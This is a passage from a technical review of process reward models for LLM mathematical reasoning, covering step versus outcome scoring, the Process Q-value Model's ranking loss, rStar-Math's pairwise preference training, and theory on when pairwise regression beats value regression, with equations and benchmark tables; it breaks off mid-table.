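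The search experiments are more encouraging. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of up to 33 per cent for best-of-N and 22 per cent for beam search, on mathematics and programming problems. The beam search result is of some interest because beam search compares scores under different prefixes, and training on pairs that share a prefix does not ensure that those scores are comparable. Apparently this did little harm, perhaps because training started from a model that already had an absolute scale. However, the MATH test used only 100 problems, so each accuracy there has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

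### One grade or one for each step

Grading every step creates more chances to be wrong, and it may not improve best-of-N. Lee and colleagues tested this beyond mathematics, on 14 subjects from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, including law and health. They compared outcome and process reward models, each in a version that outputs a score directly and a "generative" version that first writes out a verification. Within each setting, all four used the same base model.

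On mathematics, with the human labels of PRM800K, the direct process model beat the direct outcome model, as usual, and both generative models beat the direct ones. Across the 14 subjects, step scoring lost its advantage. In best-of-N, the direct outcome model did about as well as the direct process model, the generative process model did worse, and the generative outcome model did best overall.

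Lee and colleagues attribute the change partly to the length of solutions. If a reward model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct solution of 10 steps passes in full 60 per cent of the time, and one of 30 steps 21 per cent. When step scores are multiplied, their logarithms add up, and so do the errors in those logarithms. Under mild assumptions, Lee and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of a process model's log-score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while that of an outcome model stays bounded. In their measurements, too, the process models fell well behind the outcome models at telling right solutions from wrong ones as solutions got longer.

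Another cause is that some solutions recover from a mistake. A process model normally trains only on steps up to the first mistake, on the assumption that no later step can be right. Both process models did badly on solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. They did worse with a 7-billion-parameter base than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, while the outcome models improved with size. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger process models had learned the assumption better.

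The quality of the labels differed too. Outside mathematics, the step labels came from Llama-3.1-70B, while the outcome labels came from known answers. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the direct process model became much worse. Their result therefore shows what to expect in fields where good step labels are hard to get, which at present is most fields, but not that step scoring is inferior when the labels are good. The winning generative model also took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as either direct model, and the policy could use that time to write more solutions.

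An outcome model is no substitute in beam search or MCTS, which need scores for unfinished solutions. But step scores do not require step labels. Jia and colleagues took the Math-Shepherd solutions, threw away the step labels and kept only whether each final answer was right. Their model estimates for each prefix the probability $e_t$ that it already contains an error, and combines these into one estimate for the whole solution:

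$$\hat e = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t e_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(e_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(e_j/\tau)}.$$

The loss is then the cross-entropy between $\hat e$ and the outcome. Prefixes with higher error estimates get larger weights, and a smaller $\tau$ strengthens this effect. Using only the largest estimate failed because the last prefix contains the whole solution, which is enough to predict the outcome. The model learned to judge that prefix and gave the earlier ones a meaningless constant score. With the softer weights, every prefix affects the loss, and the method beat earlier ones that also learn step scores from outcomes, both at locating errors and in best-of-N selection. It assumes that a right answer means every step was right, so solutions that recover from a mistake give it false labels.

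## Ranking the steps within one solution: the Process Q-value Model

Cross-entropy training compares each step's score only with that step's own label. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) instead train their Process Q-value Model (PQM) on an ordering of all the steps in one solution. At search time, PQM still scores each candidate separately, so its output is an absolute score even though its loss is a ranking loss.

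### The order that values should follow

Li and Li define the Q-value of step $t$ as the log-odds of reaching the right answer after it,

$$Q_t = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the chance that a policy continuing from the first $t$ steps gets the answer right. A chance of 0.5 gives a Q-value of 0, and a chance of 0.9 gives 2.2. The policy in this definition is an ideal, optimal one, not the model that will run the search.

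The Process Q-value Model is based on two assumptions about an ideal policy. The first is that, after a correct prefix, the policy is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one. The second is that it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

The order of the Q-values follows from averaging. Take a correct prefix and let $q$ be the chance that the next step is correct too. Write $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ for the chances of success after a correct and a wrong next step. The chance of success now is

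$$p_{\text{now}} = q\,p_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{wrong}}.$$

A weighted average lies between the two values it averages, so a correct step raises the chance of success and a wrong step lowers it. The sizes of the two changes are

$$p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{now}} = (1-q)(p_{\text{right}}-p_{\text{wrong}}), \qquad p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{wrong}} = q\,(p_{\text{right}}-p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

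Suppose $q$ is 0.95 and the two chances are 0.90 and 0.10. Then $p_{\text{now}}$ is 0.86. A correct step raises it by 0.04, while a wrong step lowers it by 0.76, which is 19 times as much. The same averaging applies after a mistake. Each further wrong step is a missed chance to recover, so the value keeps falling. With $Q_0$ for the value before any step, $c_1, c_2, \dots$ for the correct steps and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ for the wrong ones, the theorem reads

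$$Q_{c_{k+1}} > Q_{c_k} > Q_0 \gg Q_{w_k} > Q_{w_{k+1}} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

In the proof, all correct prefixes of the same length have the same chance of success, but in practice their chances differ. A correct step can lower the policy's chance of success by committing it to a difficult method when an easier one was available. The theorem therefore describes correct steps only on average.

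Li and Li checked the order with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy. They took 256 solutions and sampled 32 continuations from each prefix. The average chance of success rose along correct steps and was generally above 0.5, while after wrong steps it was generally below 0.15. The check is coarse because they counted every prefix from a rejected solution as wrong.

If the ideal policy never made a mistake after a correct step and never recovered from a wrong one, its probability of success after each step would be 1 or 0. The targets would then match a step classifier's labels, so Li and Li present cross-entropy training as a special case of their framework.

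### A ranking loss with a fixed zero

PQM's loss adapts the Plackett–Luce model. For a solution with correct steps $C$ and wrong steps $W$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \ln \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{i=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_i}} + \sum_{w\in W} e^{Q_w+\zeta}}, \qquad Q_{c_0}=0.$$

Each term compares a correct step's score with the starting value, the scores of the earlier correct steps and the scores of all the wrong steps. It adds the margin $\zeta$ to each wrong step's score before comparing. With $\zeta=4$, a wrong step that scores −3 counts as if it scored 1, so training keeps lowering its score.

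Suppose a solution has two correct steps scoring 0.5 and 1, followed by a wrong step scoring −3. Without a margin, removing the wrong step from the comparison would reduce the loss by only 6 per cent. Almost all the remaining loss comes from the order of the correct steps. With a margin of $\zeta=4$, removing the wrong step would reduce the loss by 68 per cent.

Wrong steps appear only in the denominators, so the loss pushes all of them down without ranking them against each other. The theorem ranks them, but the training data can't support that ranking. PQM learns from the Math-Shepherd labels, which come from rollouts and mark every step after the first failure as wrong without checking it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how such labels can mark a wrong step as correct because the policy repairs it later, or a correct step as wrong because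 the policy fails after it. In the second case, all the later steps are also marked wrong.

The fixed value $Q_{c_0}=0$ helps make scores comparable across solutions, which best-of-N requires. If PQM ranked only the steps within each solution, adding a constant to all of a solution's scores would not change the Plackett–Luce loss, so different solutions could have different baselines. All solutions start from the problem itself, so fixing the value of that starting point gives them a common reference. Training pushes correct steps above 0 and wrong steps well below it, so a wrong step in one solution should score lower than a correct step in another, although the loss never compares the two directly.

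The fixed zero also makes PQM similar to a classifier. Apart from the leading factor, the loss for a solution with a single step and no margin is the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln\sigma(Q)$ if the step is correct and $-\ln(1-\sigma(Q))$ if it is wrong. PQM differs from this only in adding a margin and comparing steps within the same solution.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, argue that PQM's scores are not comparable across solutions, because shifting all the scores in one solution leaves their order intact. The shift does preserve the order, but it changes the loss if the starting value stays at 0. The objection still holds in part, because the loss never compares two correct steps from different solutions and so contains no information about which of two correct prefixes is more promising.

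A score also does not mean the same thing on different problems. In the theorem, $Q_0$ is the log-odds of solving the problem from scratch, which is high for an easy problem and low for a hard one. Setting it to 0 for every problem removes that difference, so a score of 0 does not mean a 50 per cent chance of success. This is harmless in best-of-N but not when scores are compared across problems. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues pooled solutions to different questions and ranked them all by score, their own probability-based model was better than PQM at placing the correct ones near the top.

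### A faulty fourth step

Li and Li illustrate the scores with a solution to the equation $x = \sqrt{11-2x}+4$, whose only answer is 5. The fourth step drops a minus sign from the right-hand side, which should be $-2x$.

| Step | Cross-entropy score | PQM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. $x-4=\sqrt{11-2x}$ | 0.916 | −0.308 |
| 2. $(x-4)^2=(\sqrt{11-2x})^2$ | 0.882 | −0.053 |
| 3. $x^2-8x+16=11-2x$ | 0.848 | −0.070 |
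| 4. $x^2-8x+5=2x$ | 0.628 | −5.445 |
| 5. $x^2-10x+5=0$ | 0.584 | −5.493 |
| 6. $(x-5)(x-1)=0$ | 0.489 | −6.164 |
| 7. The answer is 5 and 1 | 0.399 | −6.811 |

Both models' scores fall at the error, by 1.2 in log-odds for the cross-entropy model and by 5.4 for PQM. The margin explains some of this difference, because it trains PQM to put a wide gap there. The theorem's finer predictions hold less well. All three correct steps score slightly below 0 instead of above it, and the third scores a little lower than the second.

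Li and Li also report PQM's scores for four more solutions to this equation. The solutions' lowest step scores are −1.41, −3.64, −6.38 and −6.50. Only the one with −1.41 reaches the right answer, so best-of-N would choose correctly among them. However, the correct solution gets its lowest score on its last step, where the theorem predicts the highest.

### Same data, different losses

For the main experiment, Li and Li trained reward models on Math-Shepherd, using the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model but different losses. Three policies each generated 128 solutions to every problem in MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A solution's score was its lowest step score. The table gives best-of-128 accuracy in per cent.

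| Training | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| Outcome reward model | 38.2 | 28.2 | 43.2 |
| Squared error on 0–1 labels | 38.4 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| PQM, $\zeta=2$ | 41.2 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| PQM, $\zeta=4$ | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |

The paper's headline result is an 11.6-point gain over cross-entropy for Llama-3-70B, from 39.8 to 51.4. Cross-entropy was not the best baseline for this policy, and the gain over the outcome model is 8.2 points.

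The headline result also uses $\zeta=2$, the margin that works best for Llama-3-70B. With that margin, PQM falls behind cross-entropy on the other two policies, but with $\zeta=4$ it beats cross-entropy on all three, by 2.6, 2.0 and 8.0 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the two smaller gains are weak evidence by themselves. Gains of 3.5, 3.4 and 1.2 points with $\zeta=4$ on GSM-Plus, a set of 2,400 varied grade-school problems, support them.

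For Llama-3-70B, PQM's lead over cross-entropy also grew with the number of solutions, from 4.0 points with 8 solutions to 11.6 with 128. Accuracy under cross-entropy fell from 43.6 to 39.8 per cent, while accuracy under PQM with $\zeta=2$ rose from 47.6 to 51.4. The cross-entropy model evidently gave some wrong solutions very high scores.

The choice of base model affected accuracy more than the choice of loss. Across six base models trained with the PQM loss, accuracy on MetaMath-Mistral's solutions ranged from 33.2 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47.6 per cent for the same model tuned to follow mathematical instructions before PQM training.

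The amount of data also complicates the comparison. With half of the training set, the reward models trained with either loss scored about 20 per cent on MetaMath-Mistral's solutions, below the 24.4 per cent for a random pick. With three-quarters of the data, cross-entropy reached 33.6 and PQM 38.0, and both improved again with the full set. Since neither had levelled off, the results may partly reflect how quickly the models learn under each loss rather than how well they can eventually do.

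### Order without a margin

To measure the effect of the margin, Li and Li retrained PQM with several values of $\zeta$. They used about 390,000 of the 440,000 training solutions, leaving out the long ones to save computation. These are again accuracies for best-of-128 on MATH500:

| Margin $\zeta$ | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
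| 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| 8 | 44.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

Without a margin, PQM scored much lower on the first two policies than the cross-entropy classifier, which scored 42.0 and 37.0. The classifier had slightly more training data, but this can hardly explain the gap, because PQM with $\zeta=4$ did about as well on the smaller set as on the full one. So for these policies, learning the order of the steps was not enough. On Llama-3-70B, however, PQM beat cross-entropy by 6.8 points even without a margin.

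Li and Li explain that a small margin fails to capture the gap between correct and wrong steps, while a large one obscures the order among the correct steps. They score a solution by its lowest step score, which suggests why the gap matters more. If values rise along correct steps, as the theorem predicts, the lowest score in a fully correct solution is the first one, and the order of the later steps doesn't affect the selection. How far the scores fall at wrong steps separates correct solutions from wrong ones. Because PQM's scores represent the chance of success, the last step's score would have been a more natural choice, but Li and Li followed earlier practice.

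Using the full order from the theorem, which ranks the wrong steps as well, lowered accuracy at $\zeta=4$ from 44.6 to 40.2 per cent for MetaMath-Mistral and from 48.2 to 46.0 for Llama-3-70B, as one would expect if the labels of later wrong steps are unreliable. A third version, which kept only the first wrong step, scored 40.8 for MetaMath-Mistral and 49.8 for Llama-3-70B, so including the later wrong steps helped with MetaMath-Mistral but slightly hurt with Llama-3-70B.

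### How the loss fared in other hands

Later researchers have used the PQM loss as a baseline and measured smaller gains from it. The closest retest comes from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), who propose a reward model that also reads solutions from the last step backwards in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*. For comparison, they trained forward-reading models on Math-Shepherd with three losses, using $\zeta=4$ for PQM, and tested them on the solutions that Li and Li had sampled. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, averaged over best-of-8 to best-of-128.

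| Base model | Policy | Cross-entropy | Squared error | PQM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| | MuggleMath-13B | 25.1 | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 40.2 | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 32.8 | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| | MuggleMath-13B | 25.9 | 31.8 | 31.0 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 41.4 | 41.8 | 44.2 |

The PQM loss beats cross-entropy in all six rows, though sometimes by less than a point. Squared error, which did poorly in Li and Li's experiment, beats the PQM loss in four of the six. With the DeepSeek model and 128 solutions from Llama-3-70B, the case closest to Li and Li's headline result, the PQM loss scored 42.4 and cross-entropy 41.2. Li and Li had found 47.8 and 39.8 at the same margin. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used a learning rate 15 times as high as the one Li and Li list for their ablations. The size of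 the advantage evidently depends on such training settings.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues also retrained PQM and a step classifier on the same data and base model. With 128 solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-8B, PQM reached 55.8 per cent on MATH500 and the classifier 54.6, but with 8, 16 or 32 solutions the classifier was slightly ahead. On MetaMath-Mistral's solutions, PQM led by 40.4 to 38.0. Zhang, Shan and colleagues' own model estimates the chance that each step is wrong, given that the earlier ones were right, and multiplies together the steps' chances of being right. It scored 56.6 and 41.6 in the same two tests. A model can therefore connect the steps of a solution without comparing them, and one whose score is a probability did at least as well here. Researchers have also used PQM to guide beam search and as a reward in reinforcement learning.

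Results on locating errors conflict. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on rollout labels for 80,000 solutions. The PQM loss scored 37.9 on ProcessBench, against 31.0 for squared error and 27.7 for cross-entropy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, found that cross-entropy beat the PQM loss on three of the four parts of ProcessBench. One possible reason is that PQM has no natural cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. A cut-off at 0 would reject all three correct steps in the equation above.

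In the experiment by Lee, Hong and Lee, better error location didn't lead to better selection. In best-of-8 on MATH500, the PQM loss scored 44.0 per cent and the other two losses each scored 45.4. Changing the labels had a larger effect. Their labelling method needs no rollouts. It labels a step by how much the step raises a language model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones. With these labels, the score rose to 48.2 for cross-entropy and 46.2 for the PQM loss.

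## Turning search values into pairs: rStar-Math and the theory of when pairing helps

PQM learns to rank successive steps within a single solution, but a search has to choose among the next steps a policy might take from the same prefix. Monte Carlo tree search already assigns a value to each of these steps, and a reward model could simply be trained to predict these values. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the values only to identify good and bad steps, then trained its reward model on pairs of one good and one bad step. This model guided search slightly better than one trained to predict the values.

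Guan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the search values. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, have since worked out conditions under which pairing helps, and they give a different main reason why it does.

The practice of building pairs from search values predates rStar-Math. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) derives preferences by comparing the search values of two next steps from the same state. *o1-Coder* (2024), an attempt to replicate OpenAI's o1 model for programming, describes two ways to train a reward model from the same search tree, either on the value of each step or on pairs in which the step with the higher value is preferred.

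### How rStar-Math collects its values

Guan and colleagues wanted small language models to teach themselves harder mathematics. They gathered 747,000 problems with known answers and ran MCTS on them. From each prefix, the policy writes eight candidates for the next step. Each candidate is Python code with the reasoning in a comment. The system runs the code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the candidate if the program fails. A wrong step can still pass this check, because a program can run without error and compute the wrong quantity.

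When a rollout reaches a final answer, the system adds 1 to the total of every step on the path if the answer is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. A step's value is its total divided by its number of visits. If $N_+$ of the visits ended in success and $N_-$ in failure, the value is

$$Q = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N_+ + N_-} = 2\hat p - 1,$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate. A value of 0 means that half of the rollouts succeeded.

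The procedure runs four times. Each round's search produces the data to train a new policy and a new reward model for the next round. No small model is good enough to start with, so in the first round a 236-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, writes the solutions. It takes so much compute that the search is limited to eight rollouts per problem. Later rounds use a 7-billion-parameter policy and 16 rollouts, and the last round allows up to 128 on problems that are still unsolved. From the third round on, a new step's total starts at the reward model's prediction instead of zero.

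By the end, the search had found the reference answer to 90.25 per cent of the problems. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the rest by hand and found that 19 had wrong reference answers.

### From values to pairs

For each prefix, Guan and colleagues take the two candidate steps with the highest values and the two with the lowest. The high ones must lead to a correct final answer and the low ones to an incorrect one. Suppose the eight candidates have values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0, −0.3, −0.7 and −1. The first two count as good and the last two as bad, which makes four pairs. The middle four are not used. The training data do not record that 0.9 is higher than 0.8, or that these good and bad steps differ more in value than those under some other prefix.

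The reward model, which Guan and colleagues call a process preference model, learns from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss. With $x$ for the problem, $y^+$ and $y^-$ for prefixes that end in a good and a bad step, and $r$ for the model's score, the loss at one prefix is

$$L = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2} \ln \sigma\!\left(r(x,y_i^+) - r(x,y_j^-)\right).$$

Problems on which every solution succeeds or every solution fails supply no pairs.

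Two solutions that share every step but the last rarely give different answers, so for the last step Guan and colleagues compare complete solutions. They pair the two correct ones with the highest average step values against the two incorrect ones with the lowest. Only here do the members of a pair have different prefixes. These pairs also train the model to choose among finished solutions, which is its final task in the search.

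The preference model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, with the word-prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A tanh function keeps this score between −1 and 1. Without that limit, training would keep widening the gap between two steps' scores if the same step always won. Here the gap can't exceed 2, so training pushes clearly good steps towards 1 and clearly bad ones towards −1. The limit also largely fixes the constant that Bradley–Terry training normally leaves free, since raising every score would push those near 1 past 1. Scores for clear cases should therefore look a lot like a classifier's output. The limit does less to determine the scores of steps in the middle of the range.

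At test time, the search generates 32 candidates for each step, scores them with the preference model and runs four rollouts per step. It returns the finished solution with the highest score.

### How much noise explains

Guan and colleagues argue that even extensive rollouts can't show which of several correct steps is best or which of several wrong steps is worst. They think the resulting values do reliably separate correct steps from incorrect ones, and pairing uses only that distinction.

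The three steps used earlier have success chances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, so their true values on the scale from −1 to 1 are 0.20, 0.10 and −0.80. With eight independent rollouts per step, the measured gap between the first two has a standard error of 0.49, about five times the true gap of 0.10. The measured gap between the first and third has a standard error of 0.41, but the true gap is 1.00. A model trained on the measured values has to fit both gaps, while rStar-Math's selection would favour pairing the first step with the third.

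But noise alone gives neither pairwise nor absolute training an obvious advantage. In absolute training, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average label, so errors that are too high as often as too low cancel out over many examples. Pairs are noisy too. Two steps that each have a 0.5 chance of success get different values after eight rollouts 80 per cent of the time, and choosing the highest and lowest of eight candidates makes a spurious gap even more likely. The pair then marks one of two equal steps as better, but these errors also cancel out over many examples.

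Some errors don't cancel. From the third round on, each step's total includes the earlier reward model's prediction, so the label of a step with few visits reflects that model's mistakes. Values also vary with the problem's difficulty. Almost every step may score close to 1 on an easy problem and close to −1 on a hard one. A model that predicts values has to learn how hard each problem is, although this makes no difference to the choice between two next steps. Lee, Kim and colleagues focus their theory on this error from problem difficulty.

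### The comparison with value regression

To test the pairwise loss, Guan and colleagues trained two more models for comparison, one that predicts the step values by squared error and an outcome reward model. All three models used fourth-round data and the same architecture and training settings, and guided the same final policy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 16 solutions per problem on AIME and AMC and 8 on the other benchmarks.

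| Benchmark | Outcome model, best-of-N | Value regression, MCTS | Preference model, MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.6 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 55.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 55.5 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 (English) | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

The preference model beats value regression on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The largest gap, on AIME 2024, is the least informative because that benchmark has only 30 problems, so 3.3 points is a single problem. The AMC gap is also one problem, worth 2.5 points. On MATH, the lead is six problems out of 500. If the two models were equally good, one or the other would still lead on all seven benchmarks about once in 64 times. The preference model is therefore probably the better of these two trained models, by a point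 or two.

It is less certain that the loss made the preference model better, because the training examples differed too. The value-regression model was trained on whole solutions and predicted the values of all their steps at once. The preference model was trained on good and bad steps paired under the same prefix. Part of its lead may come from this sharper contrast in the data, which could also have been used to train a regression model.

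Pairing does not explain the much larger gap between the outcome model and the other two, because the outcome model also learned from pairs, with the same kind of loss. But it could only choose among finished solutions, and it was given much less computation. The tree search writes so many candidates that each of its solutions takes an average of 5,453 generated tokens on MATH and 15,693 on AIME.

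Another of Guan and colleagues' experiments suggests that the quality of the values matters more than the loss, and that pairing does not make up for bad values. They kept the first-round policy fixed and combined it with the preference model from each round. Alone, the policy solved 69.6 per cent of MATH problems. Search with the first-round preference model raised this to 75.2, and search with the later three raised it to 84.1, 85.2 and 87.0. All four models used the same pairwise loss. The 8.9-point gain from the first model to the second coincided with the second round's data, which had twice as many rollouts per problem and came from the small policy itself. Guan and colleagues attribute the first model's weakness to unreliable values from too few rollouts.

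The final preference model also worked with policies whose searches it had not learned from. Four policies, three of them new to it, solved between 68.0 and 78.4 per cent of MATH problems without search and between 85.4 and 89.4 per cent with it. The model might not have transferred this well, since a step's chance of success depends on the policy. Building pairs from only the best and worst steps may help, because those steps are more likely to be plainly right or plainly wrong whatever the policy. But this was a mild test, because all four policies had been fine-tuned on solutions from the same search.

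### Learning levels and learning differences

Lee, Kim and colleagues start from the situation Guan and colleagues faced, in which numerical rewards are available and pairing is optional. They note that earlier results conflict. For example, neither preferences nor numerical returns were consistently better in reward learning for Atari games.

Their data consist of $N_x$ problems with $N_a$ candidates each, so there are $N = N_xN_a$ rewards in total. Candidate $j$ for problem $x_i$ is $a_{ij}$, and its reward is $r_{ij}$, which may include noise. Value regression chooses the scoring function $f$ that minimises

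$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(f(x_i,a_{ij}) - r_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Value difference regression fits the gaps between candidates for the same problem. It minimises the average of

$$\left(\left[f(x_i,a_{ij}) - f(x_i,a_{ik})\right] - \left[r_{ij} - r_{ik}\right]\right)^2$$

over all such pairs. The computation doesn't grow with the number of pairs. Averaging the squared differences gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as subtracting each problem's average error and squaring what is left.

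If two steps have values of 0.9 and 0.8, value difference regression trains the model to reproduce the gap of 0.1, whereas a preference pair like rStar-Math's records only which step has the higher value. Lee, Kim and colleagues' theorems cover neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the selection of extreme pairs, so they apply to rStar-Math only by analogy.

The theory assumes that the true reward splits into two parts:

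$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x).$$

The first part, $f^*$, is a function the model can learn. The second, $b^*$, depends only on the problem and can take any form. It might reflect how hard the problem is or how generous the grader was. Since $b^*$ adds the same amount to every candidate for a problem, it can't change which one is best. Lee, Kim and colleagues judge a model by its regret, the average reward lost by taking the candidate it scores highest instead of the best one.

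### Two problems and two approaches

An example from their proof, adapted here so that the rewards are chances of success, shows how the problem-only term can do harm. A policy can try approach A or B on an easy problem and a hard one, each making up half of the data.

| | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.70, in 25% of attempts | 0.60, in 75% of attempts |
| Hard problem | 0.10, in 75% of attempts | 0.00, in 25% of attempts |

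Approach A is better by 0.10 on both problems. The easy problem adds 0.60 to both approaches, and this is the problem-only term.

Suppose the model can give each approach only one score, whatever the problem. Value regression then gives each approach its average reward:

$$A:\; 0.25\times 0.70 + 0.75\times 0.10 = 0.25, \qquad B:\; 0.75\times 0.60 + 0.25\times 0 = 0.45.$$

It ranks B above A and loses 0.10 on each problem. B looks good because the policy mostly tries it on the easy problem, an example of Simpson's paradox. The wrong scores have an average squared error of 0.0675. Scores of 0.10 for A and 0 for B would rank the approaches correctly but have a larger error of 0.18.

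Subtracting one value from the other within each problem removes the 0.60. A leads by $0.70-0.60=0.10$ on the easy problem and by $0.10-0=0.10$ on the hard one. The correct scores reproduce both gaps exactly, while the scores from value regression predict a gap of −0.20.

More data makes value regression more likely to choose the wrong scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues let the model choose between these two sets of scores and draw the problems at random. With 100 draws, value regression picks the wrong set with a probability above 99.9 per cent. Value difference regression picks the right set if at least one draw has both approaches among its candidates. With two candidates per draw, the probability that none of $N_x$ draws includes both approaches is $(5/8)^{N_x}$, which is under 1 per cent for ten draws.

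The trouble arises only because the model can't represent difficulty. A language model given the problem may well detect that it is easy, and if it learned the 0.60 correctly, value regression would get the order right too. Pairing helps a real reward model more when the model is worse at predicting the part of the reward that all candidates share.

### What the theorems guarantee

Lee, Kim and colleagues first consider a model that chooses among $K$ possible scoring functions. They measure its error after subtracting each problem's average score and average reward, because only the differences that remain affect the choice. Let $\varepsilon$ be the misspecification error, the smallest average squared error that any of the $K$ functions achieves when predicting the true rewards. Let $F$ be the largest size of a score, $R$ the largest size of a reward and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise.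 Apart from constant factors, the following bounds hold with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{value regression:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\ln\frac{K}{\delta},$$

$$\text{value difference regression:}\quad \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}\right)\ln\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

The first bound contains $2\varepsilon$, which no amount of data reduces, and the second doesn't. With differencing, the bound also divides the term $FR$ by the total number of rewards instead of the number of problems. For 1,000 problems with eight candidates each, that is 8,000 instead of 1,000, which matters when rewards vary much more between problems than between candidates. Both bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove by themselves that value regression does worse, but the example with two approaches proves that it can.

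Another result shows that the regret is at most $2\gamma\sqrt{C-1}$, where $\gamma^2$ is the bound on the squared error and $C$ measures how rarely the data include a candidate that the model might put first. If the rarest such candidate makes up 5 per cent of the data for every problem, $C$ is 20 and the regret is at most $8.7\gamma$. Neither method can be relied on to judge steps that the training search almost never tried.

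Differencing helps only as far as the assumption about $b^*$ holds. If the model misjudges some candidates for a problem more than others, subtraction leaves that error in place. Lee, Kim and colleagues prove that without the assumption, every learning method, pairwise or not, has some reward function on which its expected regret is at least of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. In rStar-Math, this could matter for a wrong step that the policy often repairs. If the aim is to judge correctness, that step's value is too high relative to its neighbours, and comparing it with them doesn't lower it.

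### When absolute values do better

For linear models, which compute a score as a weighted sum of $d$ features, neither method always wins. The bound for value regression again contains misspecification terms, one of which doesn't shrink with more data. If the model is well specified, meaning that it can represent the true rewards exactly, those terms vanish. Apart from constants and logarithms, this leaves

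$$\text{value regression:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{value difference regression:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}.$$

The number $d_C$ counts the independent directions in which candidates for the same problem differ, so it is never larger than $d$. The factor $\alpha_0$ is large when the data rarely cover some directions in feature space, and $\alpha_C$ is the same measure for the differences between candidates. The first terms seem to favour differencing, but Lee, Kim and colleagues also derive a sharper bound for value regression, whose noise term is no larger than the one for differencing. The second terms can favour either method.

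One of their examples shows why. Suppose every problem has a common step with reward $\theta$ and a rare step with reward $2\theta$, and the rare step makes up 1 per cent of the data. The task is to learn $\theta$, which is also the gap between the two rewards. Value regression can learn $\theta$ from the common step alone, because the model sets the gap equal to that step's reward. Value difference regression learns nothing from two copies of the same step, and only 2 per cent of pairs contain both kinds. In the bounds, $\alpha_0^2$ is 3.9 and $\alpha_C^2$ is 50.5.

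Absolute values therefore have the advantage when candidates for the same problem rarely differ in the way that matters and the model also correctly links the level of the reward to the gap. If that link is wrong, for instance because some problems add an unknown amount to both steps, value regression leads to the wrong conclusion from the common step.

### The two methods in simulation and response selection

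Lee, Kim and colleagues built a simulation that let them vary both conditions. Each problem has eight possible candidates in two groups of four, and the true value depends only on the group. For each problem, the training data come mostly from one group, with a small probability of drawing from the other. The simulation also adds a term of adjustable size that depends only on the problem. The true values have a root mean square of 1. Each training set has 200 problems, with eight candidates sampled for each.

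The table shows the regret of value regression minus that of value difference regression, so a positive number means that pairing did better.

| Share of data from the less-sampled group | No problem-only term | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
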